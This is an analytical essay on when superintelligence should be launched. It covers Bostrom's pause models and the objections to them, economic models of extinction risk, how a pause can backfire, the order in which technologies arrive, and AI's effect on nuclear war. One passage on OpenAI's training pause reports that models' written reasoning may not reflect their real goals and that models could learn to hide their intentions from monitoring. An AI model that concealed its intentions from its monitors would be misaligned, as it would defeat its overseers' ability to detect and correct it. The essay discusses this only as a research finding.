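So far the model assumes that someone could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's more realistic version has two phases. Before a system capable of AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and theories about what that system will be like. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities for safety research.

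He therefore assumed that safety progress would be fastest just after the system appeared. In his main example, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The risk falls by almost half over the first 1.3 years. Progress slows over time because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

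The table shows the best pause after the system appears, for different levels of launch risk today. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system appears.

| Time until the system exists | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
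| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of the answers are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress slows. The table therefore shows that people who count individual deaths should stop waiting when the fast progress ends, not that a pause should last about a year. Nobody knows when the fast progress will end. Anthropic's experiment with AI agents as alignment researchers somewhat supports the idea of a burst of progress, but only for failures that people can already measure.

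If people could also choose how quickly to finish the first phase, hurrying would usually be best in the model. For a system ten years away with a 50 percent risk, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 8.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The best length for a pause depends on the death rate. Suppose the system already exists. If nearly general AI made the world so dangerous that the death rate doubled, the best pause at a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If doctors learned to prevent ageing without superintelligence, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

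In a final version, nobody knows the launch risk, which could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. An imperfect safety test gives new information each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, so the best plan is a rule for responding to the test results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average launch risk from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because good results justify launching sooner. In both scenarios, testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result.

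### The same pause judged by existential risk

Bostrom's schedule of safety progress does not depend on whose interests count, so we can also use it to work out which pauses would lower total existential risk. Waiting lowers this risk as long as the background hazard is below the break-even figure in the last column. Each figure is calculated at the start of the period, for a system with a 20 percent launch risk when it first appears.

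| Period after the system appears | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the start | Break-even hazard, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Next year | 25% | 13.9% | 4.7% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| Afterwards | 2% | 8.1% | 0.18% |

On these assumptions, a pause of about a year lowers total existential risk for every estimate of the hazard discussed so far. The case for pausing for longer is weaker. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, as it does in Bostrom's model. With Ord's hazard, it lasts about 82 years.

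The advice to hurry before the system appears is much less secure. In the example above, skipping a year of research during that period would reduce the chance of a safe launch by about 0.6 percent in relative terms, while avoiding a background risk of only 0.036 percent on Ord's figures. Hurrying makes sense in Bostrom's model because 2.5 percent of people in the model die each year.

A late year of delay is still worth more than an early one. Starting from a 20 percent launch risk, a year of early research reduces the risk to 19 percent, whereas the first year with the real system reduces it to 11.4 percent. This is a reason not to give up a late year of delay for an early one, but it is not a reason to refuse an early delay if both are possible. The two conflict only if an early pause makes governments or companies less willing to pause again.

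### Objections to leaving out future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström argued that Bostrom cannot avoid responsibility for his paper's conclusions by saying they follow from one moral perspective. Bostrom chose to publish that analysis first and postpone the one about future generations, and policymakers might act on what he has published. Häggström also objected that Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. More accurate estimates of risk would not answer this objection, because a gamble can raise people's life expectancy even if they never agreed to it.

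Jan Kulveit made a related criticism in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He pointed out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's perspective as a complete view of ethics, but considers it one component of a more plausible view and worth analysing separately. He added that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one.

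Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. He also complained that the paper often omits its own qualification, for example when it compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal disease. Surgery risks only the patient's life, but a failed launch would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

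Habryka's distinction matters a lot in the model. Another forum commenter recalculated the best launch date for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent. So even people who care mainly about themselves might prefer a much longer delay than Bostrom's tables suggest.

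The same commenter objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the launch risk represent the expected fraction of people killed. By the go/no-go rule, it would then be worth killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people by lottery might be wrong for other reasons. Given his answer, the 97 percent figure is not a recommendation, even for people who care only about the living.

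Some commenters worried instead about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk. Others thought he should have given more weight to slowing ageing without superintelligence. He agreed that progress on this would be a good way to make a longer delay attractive.

### What the economic models add

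Economists have similarly asked how much extinction risk faster economic growth is worth. Charles Jones addressed this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he first assumed that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that society can run the AI for as long as it likes and then stop.

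The best stopping time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones found that with γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, multiply its consumption by 55, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent chance. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent, it should never start in either case.

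Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at launch, which makes it closer to Bostrom's. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of more than one in four. Longer lives and extinction both affect people's chance of being alive, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people become richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mostly on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's model.

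Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and no change in the death rate, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But this assumes the only alternative to using AI now is never using it. If a launch twenty years later were safer, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives. Jones noted that it might be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

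Houlden (2024), in a post on *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses. Because of a coding error, the original calculations could miss the best answer. A correction in August 2025 found that a pause was optimal for some settings.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached much more cautious conclusions. They considered an AI that takes over economic decisions and either causes immediate extinction or raises growth permanently. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the largest acceptable extinction risk is 45 percent if γ is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent if it is 2. They concluded that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

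The difference from Jones comes largely from assumptions about how good life already is. Jones used estimates of what Americans would pay to avoid a risk of death. With γ at 2, these imply that wellbeing is already six-sevenths of the way to its ceiling. The results in Growiec and Prettner's tables imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value, so wellbeing is almost at the ceiling and growth can hardly improve it. If current consumption were 100 times that level, the acceptable risk in their example with γ at 1.5 would be about 6 percent rather than 0.28 percent. Their model also leaves out longer lives, the most important benefit in Jones's model.

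### How a delay can backfire

All these models assume that people can choose a launch date. In practice they can only choose a policy, such as a ban on large training runs, and the policy may increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

A hardware overhang is one way this could happen. During a pause in AI development, chip makers might keep making cheaper and faster chips. When the pause ended, developers could use all the extra computing power at once, and AI might skip the intermediate stages at which people would have found and fixed problems. More groups could also afford to build a dangerous system. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes an extreme case in which the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

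Growiec and Prettner put the historical growth of computing power at 20 to 30 percent a year. At that pace, computing power would grow 6- to 14-fold in ten years but only about 1 percent in two weeks. The overhang from better algorithms could be larger still, because algorithms have recently improved much faster than hardware.

A fairly small overhang effect could reverse the sign of a long delay. In the earlier example of a delay from 2030 to 2040, research cut the launch risk from 20 to about 16 percent, below the 19.7 percent needed on Ord's figures for the delay to help. If the overhang made the launch a quarter more dangerous, the risk would be above 20 percent and the delay would do harm.

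A critic in the forum discussion replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and that governments would end it only when they agreed that continuing was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, call for a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would leave a much smaller overhang than a limit on training runs alone. But no country has paused AI development for years and then resumed it, so there is no direct evidence of how large the effect would be in either case.

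A pause can also let less careful developers catch up. Suppose, as in Bostrom's example, that a leading company could launch today with a 20 percent risk, or pause for 3.6 months and reduce it to 13.9 percent. If a rival would launch with a 30 percent risk, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival launches first is below about 38 percent. To estimate that chance, the company would need to know how far behind its rivals are, and it might not. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A lead of that size could leave time for the most valuable part of his pause but not for a full year.

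During a pause, the world might also have AI that is powerful enough to help someone build a biological weapon but not powerful enough to provide a defence. This would raise the background hazard in the years the delay adds. In the example with a 20 percent launch risk, if the hazard were 1 percent a year, the first 1.3 years of a pause would still be worthwhile, but the next five would be harmful. The forum critic doubted that more advanced AI would help, since it might just create more danger. The calculation partly allows for this doubt, because it treats only a safe launch as ending the exposure, but it assumes that a safe superintelligence could protect people from weaker systems that are already widespread.

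Other problems are political. If a pause came too early and people decided it had been pointless, they might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into military projects with less oversight. Governments could also keep extending a temporary pause until it became permanent, giving up the benefits of superintelligence altogether. But even a failed campaign for a pause might persuade governments to spend more on safety research.

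The critic's general response was that most of these describe failed pauses, so they don't show that a successful one would be harmful. This is right, but nobody can guarantee that a pause will succeed, so someone deciding whether to support a particular law has to consider how likely it is to fail and how much harm a failure would do.

### Who pauses, and for how long?

The risks vary with who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to give up part of its own lead, because this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported doing something similar on a small scale, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing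 AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI used the time to test and strengthen the isolation of its research systems and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause in August. The company was running smaller experiments first, to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. This is closer to Bostrom's rule of waiting for test results than to a fixed delay.

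OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in its new safeguards adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part of the monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

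The episode shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay when it faces a specific danger from a specific system. It provides much less evidence about whether a company would accept a year-long pause, which would give rivals more time to catch up and cost far more.

A government moratorium could last longer, because it would bind every company in the country. It would also bring a greater risk of pointless bureaucracy, military exemptions and political pressure to make it permanent. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing launches only after a system meets certain safety standards would be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

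An international ban could stop development from moving to another country, but only if it were strictly enforced. Otherwise, work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. But strict enforcement would also leave nowhere to develop AI if the ban lasted too long, and the enforcement system might become a step towards a global dictatorship. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a close race between the United States and China. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

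## Should superintelligence arrive before or after other dangerous technologies?

If governments delay superintelligence by ten years, other dangerous technologies have ten more years to arrive first. The danger from a new way of building viruses or weapons begins when it is invented, but the models so far treat such dangers as constant from year to year. People might cope with the new technology much better if they already had a superintelligence to help them. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore considered which should come first.

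### The technological completion conjecture

The question only arises if all of these technologies are coming. Bostrom calls this assumption the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology could possibly give them. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that this can't be literally true, because resources are finite and there are far more possible machines than anyone could build. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that an advanced civilisation can obtain any significant capability that someone in it wants, even if only a small group does.

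If this is right, a country that refuses to build a dangerous technology only postpones it, and the main choice left is the order in which the technologies arrive. Sandberg's review of past bans gives the conjecture some support, because he found none that was completely effective. Bans have tended to work when the technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on a battlefield, and most countries banned human reproductive cloning, for which there was little demand. The American government largely failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and send abroad.

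Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. A lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar, and opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. A ban that eventually fails may still change the order in which technologies arrive. If it holds a technology back for thirty years and superintelligence arrives in twenty, superintelligence comes first.

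The timing of inventions also seems to depend partly on chance. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, lists inventions that came long after people could have made them. Wheeled luggage appeared in the 1970s, and the first manned hot-air balloon flew in 1783, more than 1,500 years after people were apparently flying paper lanterns on the same principle. Sandberg adds that people could have discovered vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and that doing so would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

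### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom argued that superintelligence should arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule and could produce new weapons. A superintelligence could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Humanity would therefore have to survive both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but might avoid the danger of nanotechnology if superintelligence came first. Bostrom concluded in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He repeated the argument in a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), as one step in a longer series of reversals about whether to fund nanotechnology.

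The same reasoning applies to synthetic biology, the design and construction of new or altered organisms. Suppose superintelligence arrives first, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a safe superintelligence then leaves only a 1 percent risk from biology. The chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.99, or 84.2 percent. If the dangerous biology arrives first, people face it without a superintelligence's help, at a risk of 8 percent, but they gain time for alignment research, which lowers the later AI risk to 10 percent. The chance of surviving both is then 0.92 × 0.90, or 82.8 percent, so in this example it would be better for superintelligence to come first.

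If the extra time cuts the later AI risk to 8 percent instead, survival with biology first rises to 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6 percent, and the preferred order reverses. In general, let a₁ be the AI risk if superintelligence comes first and a₂ the AI risk if it comes later. Let b be the biological risk without a superintelligence and c the biological risk that remains with a safe one. Superintelligence should come first if

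(1 − a₁)(1 − c) > (1 − b)(1 − a₂)

If waiting makes AI no safer, a₁ equals a₂ and the condition reduces to c < b. When this holds, superintelligence should come first even if it carries a 90 percent risk, because humanity faces that risk in either order. Bostrom acknowledged in *Superintelligence* that the conclusion may not hold if the risk declines over time. For the conclusion to fail in the example, the risk has to fall from 15 percent to about 8.5 percent, which would take 28 years if it fell by 2 percent of its value each year.

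The answer also depends on how well a safe superintelligence would protect people. The table varies c and keeps a₁ at 15 percent and b at 8 percent.

| Biological risk left by a safe superintelligence | Biology first is better if the later AI risk is below |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 3% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 12.2% |
| 8% (no protection) | 15% |

If c is 3 percent, biology first is already the better order at the original figure of 10 percent for the later AI risk. There is little evidence about c. Nielsen objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it would make other technologies more dangerous. Sandberg points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet still invent things we can't handle well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that people often measure the effects of advanced AI by economic growth,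 which may be a poor guide to when AI could build particular technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or bioweapons.

The risk from other technologies, b, could also be higher than people think. *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes from the reading group, includes an argument for this by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step on the way to such a civilisation must be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of us, the obstacle is probably a catastrophe that comes before superintelligence, because astronomers would also see a superintelligence that had destroyed its makers and colonised the galaxy. This would favour getting superintelligence sooner.

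But the unlikely step might be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life, and an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet. The argument also doesn't identify which technology to fear, so it is a weak basis for choosing the order in which technologies should arrive.

People could also lower b, the biological risk, without superintelligence. If better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks cut it from 8 to 4 percent, the chance of survival with biology first would be 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4 percent, which is higher than for either order in the original example.

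### Hurrying AI or slowing the other technology

Superintelligence can arrive before another dangerous technology because AI companies hurry or because governments delay the other technology, but hurrying adds to the AI risk. Suppose that dangerous biology is due in 2035 and superintelligence in 2040, when it would carry a 10 percent risk. The biology carries an 8 percent risk if it arrives before superintelligence and a 1 percent risk if it arrives after. If AI companies hurry and launch in 2034, losing six years of safety work raises the AI risk to 15 percent, and the chance of surviving both technologies rises only from 82.8 to 84.2 percent. If governments instead delay the biology until 2041, the AI risk stays at 10 percent and the chance of survival rises to 89.1 percent. Delaying the biology raises survival by more than four times as much because safety researchers lose no time.

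Hurrying might also fail to change the order. A launch in 2036 would still come after the biology, so it would shorten the period in which people face the biology without superintelligence but would not prevent it. The order also stays the same if AI was going to come first anyway. In his post for Open Philanthropy, Beckstead gave the example of advanced AI due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, due in 2060. Bringing AI forward would then have no effect on the risk from nanotechnology.

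This may be close to the real situation. Several prominent forecasts put AGI before 2030, while the self-replicating nanomachines that worried Bostrom in the early 2000s remain hypothetical. But many of the tools of synthetic biology already exist, so superintelligence cannot arrive before them. Launching it earlier could still shorten the exposure to them, but that benefit is already counted in the background hazard. The ordering argument therefore adds little to the case for hurrying AI today.

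AI could also make the other dangerous technologies arrive sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of new technology arriving within a decade. The last century produced biological weapons and the atomic bomb as well as penicillin. If AI short of superintelligence can speed up technology that much, dangerous inventions could arrive before superintelligence even on a short timeline. Slowing them would then depend partly on controlling what people use AI to invent.

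### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposes influencing the order through a general policy of differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. When he introduced the term in 2002, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

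In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated the idea for governments and research funders. They recommend considering a whole portfolio of technologies and asking how changing their relative timing could reduce a specific risk. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg, a co-author, illustrates in his own chapter. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm it does, as a universal vaccine would against a whole class of viruses. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less danger, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

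Solar power is also good evidence that people can influence timing. They kept investing in it while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of solar modules fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90 percent. Fossil fuels were already everywhere by then, which fits a claim in the October 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development* that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. That is encouraging for synthetic biology, where better screening of online DNA orders, for example, could make misuse harder even though the equipment is already widespread.

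The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach but kept its two requirements, that people can anticipate a technology's effects and can influence when it arrives. People have a mixed record of anticipating effects. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, since they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it for their stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, researchers who deliberately make a virus more transmissible can easily foresee what might go wrong.

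Even accurate prediction doesn't settle whether a technology is protective. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but makes it safer for that country to strike first. A vaccine can protect an army that plans to spread the disease. He reports that well-informed people often find it obvious whether brain–computer interfaces would be offensive or defensive, but disagree about which. Supporters think these devices could help humans keep up with AI, while critics worry that companies or governments could use them to control people.

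Superintelligence is just as hard to classify. Bostrom listed it in 2002 among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could reduce so many other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would today, and wonders how much of the change is simply because people were then discussing the dangers of nanotechnology and now discuss those of AI. He still thinks it plausible that we will need to develop superintelligence for defence. Whether to speed up or slow down AI depends on the same estimates of a₁, a₂, b and c, so the principle cannot replace them.

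Competition makes it particularly hard to slow dangerous technologies. If 20 groups could build a harmful technology, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective technologies, because a single funder who sees their value can pay for them even if all the others misjudge it. This is a good reason to put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing dangerous ones. But rivals who see each other's gains as their own losses may oppose protective technologies too.

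### Whole brain emulation

Two technologies are coupled when work on one also brings the other closer. Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Researchers attempting this would learn how brains process information, and someone could use a few of those principles to build neuromorphic AI, a machine only loosely modelled on the brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation succeeded.

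Neuromorphic AI may be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth 2017) argues that its messy design would make it hard to align, and that it would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation copies from the original brain. Eth describes safety as following a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more similar to a human brain. Safety first falls as the design gets messier, then rises sharply as the machine approaches an exact copy.

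Emulation would have problems even if it came first, and *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's doubts about it. People understand human minds better than artificial ones, but they would know much less about a modified emulation. An emulation would inherit human values, but humans are often unkind. AI designed from scratch would probably follow because it could become more powerful, so humanity would have to survive a second transition. Eth replies that emulations could make this second transition safer, because people could choose unusually intelligent and ethical individuals to copy, and the copies could work on alignment much faster than biological researchers.

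An example shows how strong the coupling can be before a push for emulation does harm. Suppose that AI designed from scratch carries a 15 percent risk, while emulation carries a 5 percent risk and reduces the risk from the later launch of AI to 8 percent. The chance of survival is then 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4 percent, with emulation and 85 percent without it, so emulation lowers total risk. But the push could produce neuromorphic AI instead. If neuromorphic AI carries a 30 percent risk, the push is beneficial only if it produces emulation in at least 86 percent of the cases in which it changes what arrives first.

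Funders might improve those odds by choosing research that helps one path more than the other. Faster computers help every path, but Eth recommended nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living synapses, because he thought emulation was unlikely to succeed without them, while neuromorphic AI needs less detail about individual brains.

By 2026, AI had moved far ahead of emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that the most advanced simulation of a whole organism reproduces the basic movements of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but cannot learn. Researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, but nobody has one for a mouse. Expert estimates for human emulation begin in the mid-2040s and generally refer to simulating a brain for only a few seconds. If AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would still take at least six months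 and probably more than a year, because people or machines would have to slice, stain and scan real brains.

The 2026 assessment also weakens Eth's argument for the benefits. He relied on an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might think about 1,000 times faster than humans. The newer estimate is up to about five times faster, using 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Small errors in modelling how synapses change could also alter the copied person's learning and personality, much as drugs do, which might make the emulation a poor choice for alignment work.

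The danger from coupling now looks small too. According to the same rough calculations, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AI forward by only about a day and shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by about nine days. Those nine days would matter mainly if a global moratorium on AI seemed likely to collapse just before emulation was ready. It is still uncertain whether emulation research helps or harms on balance, but because both effects are so small, this uncertainty matters much less than it would if the technologies were close together in time.

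### Human cognitive enhancement

Bostrom suggested in The Conversation that perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence would begin by improving human intelligence, for instance through genetic engineering. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's arguments, more intelligent people might be better able to work out how to control a superintelligence, but they might also build one sooner.

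Suppose enhancement multiplies the speed of safety research by g and the speed of AI development by f. The amount of safety work completed before superintelligence arrives then changes by a factor of g/f. It rises by 25 percent if g is 1.5 and f is 1.2, and falls by 20 percent if those values are swapped. If g and f are equal, the amount stays the same, but total existential risk still falls slightly because people spend fewer years exposed to the background hazard.

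g may be larger because developers can improve AI by trying many designs, while safety researchers must foresee some failures that nobody would survive to study. This would make intelligence more valuable for safety. But safety researchers also learn from experiments on current models, and AI companies could hire many of the most capable people. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?* reports that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser expected enhancement to be harmful, largely because he accepted Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that faster economic growth increases AI risk. Muehlhauser also noted that being smarter is not the same as being more rational. The notes disagree with Yudkowsky about whether growth raises or lowers AI risk, and if they are right, Muehlhauser loses much of his reason for expecting harm.

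Genetic enhancement would also take a long time to have any effect. A child born in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047, long after the dates in many current forecasts of AGI. Even the delay to 2040 that the AI Futures Project recommends would end when that child was 13. Enhancing embryos could therefore affect the first launch of superintelligence only if AI progress slowed greatly or governments delayed the launch by decades. Drugs or devices that made adults more intelligent could help sooner, but they could also speed up AI development.

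## How does progress in AI change the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics?

In the models so far, AI has no effect on the background hazard until a superintelligence arrives and removes it. In practice, AI probably changes the hazard much earlier, so a single value of λ cannot describe the present, the approach to superintelligence, and the period after its launch. Biologists and armed forces already use AI. As superintelligence approaches, AI may automate much of scientific research, and new weapons may appear faster than governments can adapt to them. After a safe launch, the hazard might nearly disappear, or it might continue because rival countries still have their weapons.

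The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three at once, because attackers can do more, complex systems have more weak points, and people have less time to respond. Because the terms multiply, a 50 percent increase in each would more than triple the risk (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). By the same rule, defenders could cancel a doubling of the threat by halving the vulnerability.

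### Why fast AI progress could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other largely because the victim could retaliate. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes two ways in which rapid AI progress could end this peace. One is fundamental instability, in which circumstances change so much that no peaceful arrangement would give every country a reason to keep it. The other is failure to navigate, in which such an arrangement is still possible but leaders fail to reach it because they misunderstand their situation, hold out for better terms, or cannot build trust quickly enough.

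His account of instability draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. But a settlement is useless if one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose the leaders of a country that is losing the AI race value its present position at 100, a war that stops the rival's programme at 30, and domination by the rival at 0. If they think waiting leads to domination with probability q, they value waiting at 100 × (1 − q), so they prefer war once q exceeds 70 percent.

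If the rival could guarantee them an outcome worth 60 even after winning, they would have no reason to attack. But a country with an overwhelming advantage could break its promise without fear of retaliation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that mechanisms built into AI hardware could partly solve this problem by helping a government assure others that its AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. This could help only if the other governments trusted the hardware and believed that there were no secret data centres without it.

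Fast progress also gives governments more to hide. A country cannot demonstrate a secret weapon without helping its rivals prepare for it, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. AI makes the military balance particularly hard to judge because nobody can count it like planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

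Leaders might also fail to keep the peace even when it was possible. They would be deciding under stress about technologies only a few months old. A dictator who expected AI to replace the people he depends on might start a war that benefits him and ruins his country. National pride could make it harder to share power over AI with an international body. Cotton-Barratt thinks these failures are easier to prevent than fundamental instability. For example, advisers could explain the strategic situation to leaders early, and countries could negotiate in advance how they would share power.

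Cotton-Barratt suggests that, before looking at the details, AI might seem as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. These possibilities don't cancel out. The average of 0.1 and 10 is about 5, so the expected risk is about five times as high even though nobody knows whether the risk will rise or fall. Ord's estimate for nuclear war would rise from 0.001 to 0.005 percent a year, which is still small. The estimate of the subject experts in the 2022 tournament would rise from 0.007 to about 0.036 percent, as much as Ord's entire hazard from the known risks. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it shows why uncertainty about the effect of AI is not a reason to leave the hazard unchanged.

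AI could also make peace easier to keep. Cotton-Barratt's most promising examples are arms inspections by AI systems that both sides trust, automated negotiation, and tools that help citizens hold their leaders to account. An AI inspector that reported only whether a country was breaking a treaty could reassure that country's rivals without revealing its other secrets. He expects the danger to grow before such tools are good enough and people trust them, though developing them faster might shorten the dangerous period.

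### Second-strike forces and preventive attack

A country's second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. Many of these weapons are hard to find because they are on submarines or mobile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the concern that AI could analyse intelligence well enough to locate them, and that swarms of autonomous weapons could destroy them or cut their communications. Rendall and colleagues add that missile defence might become good enough to stop the few missiles that survived.

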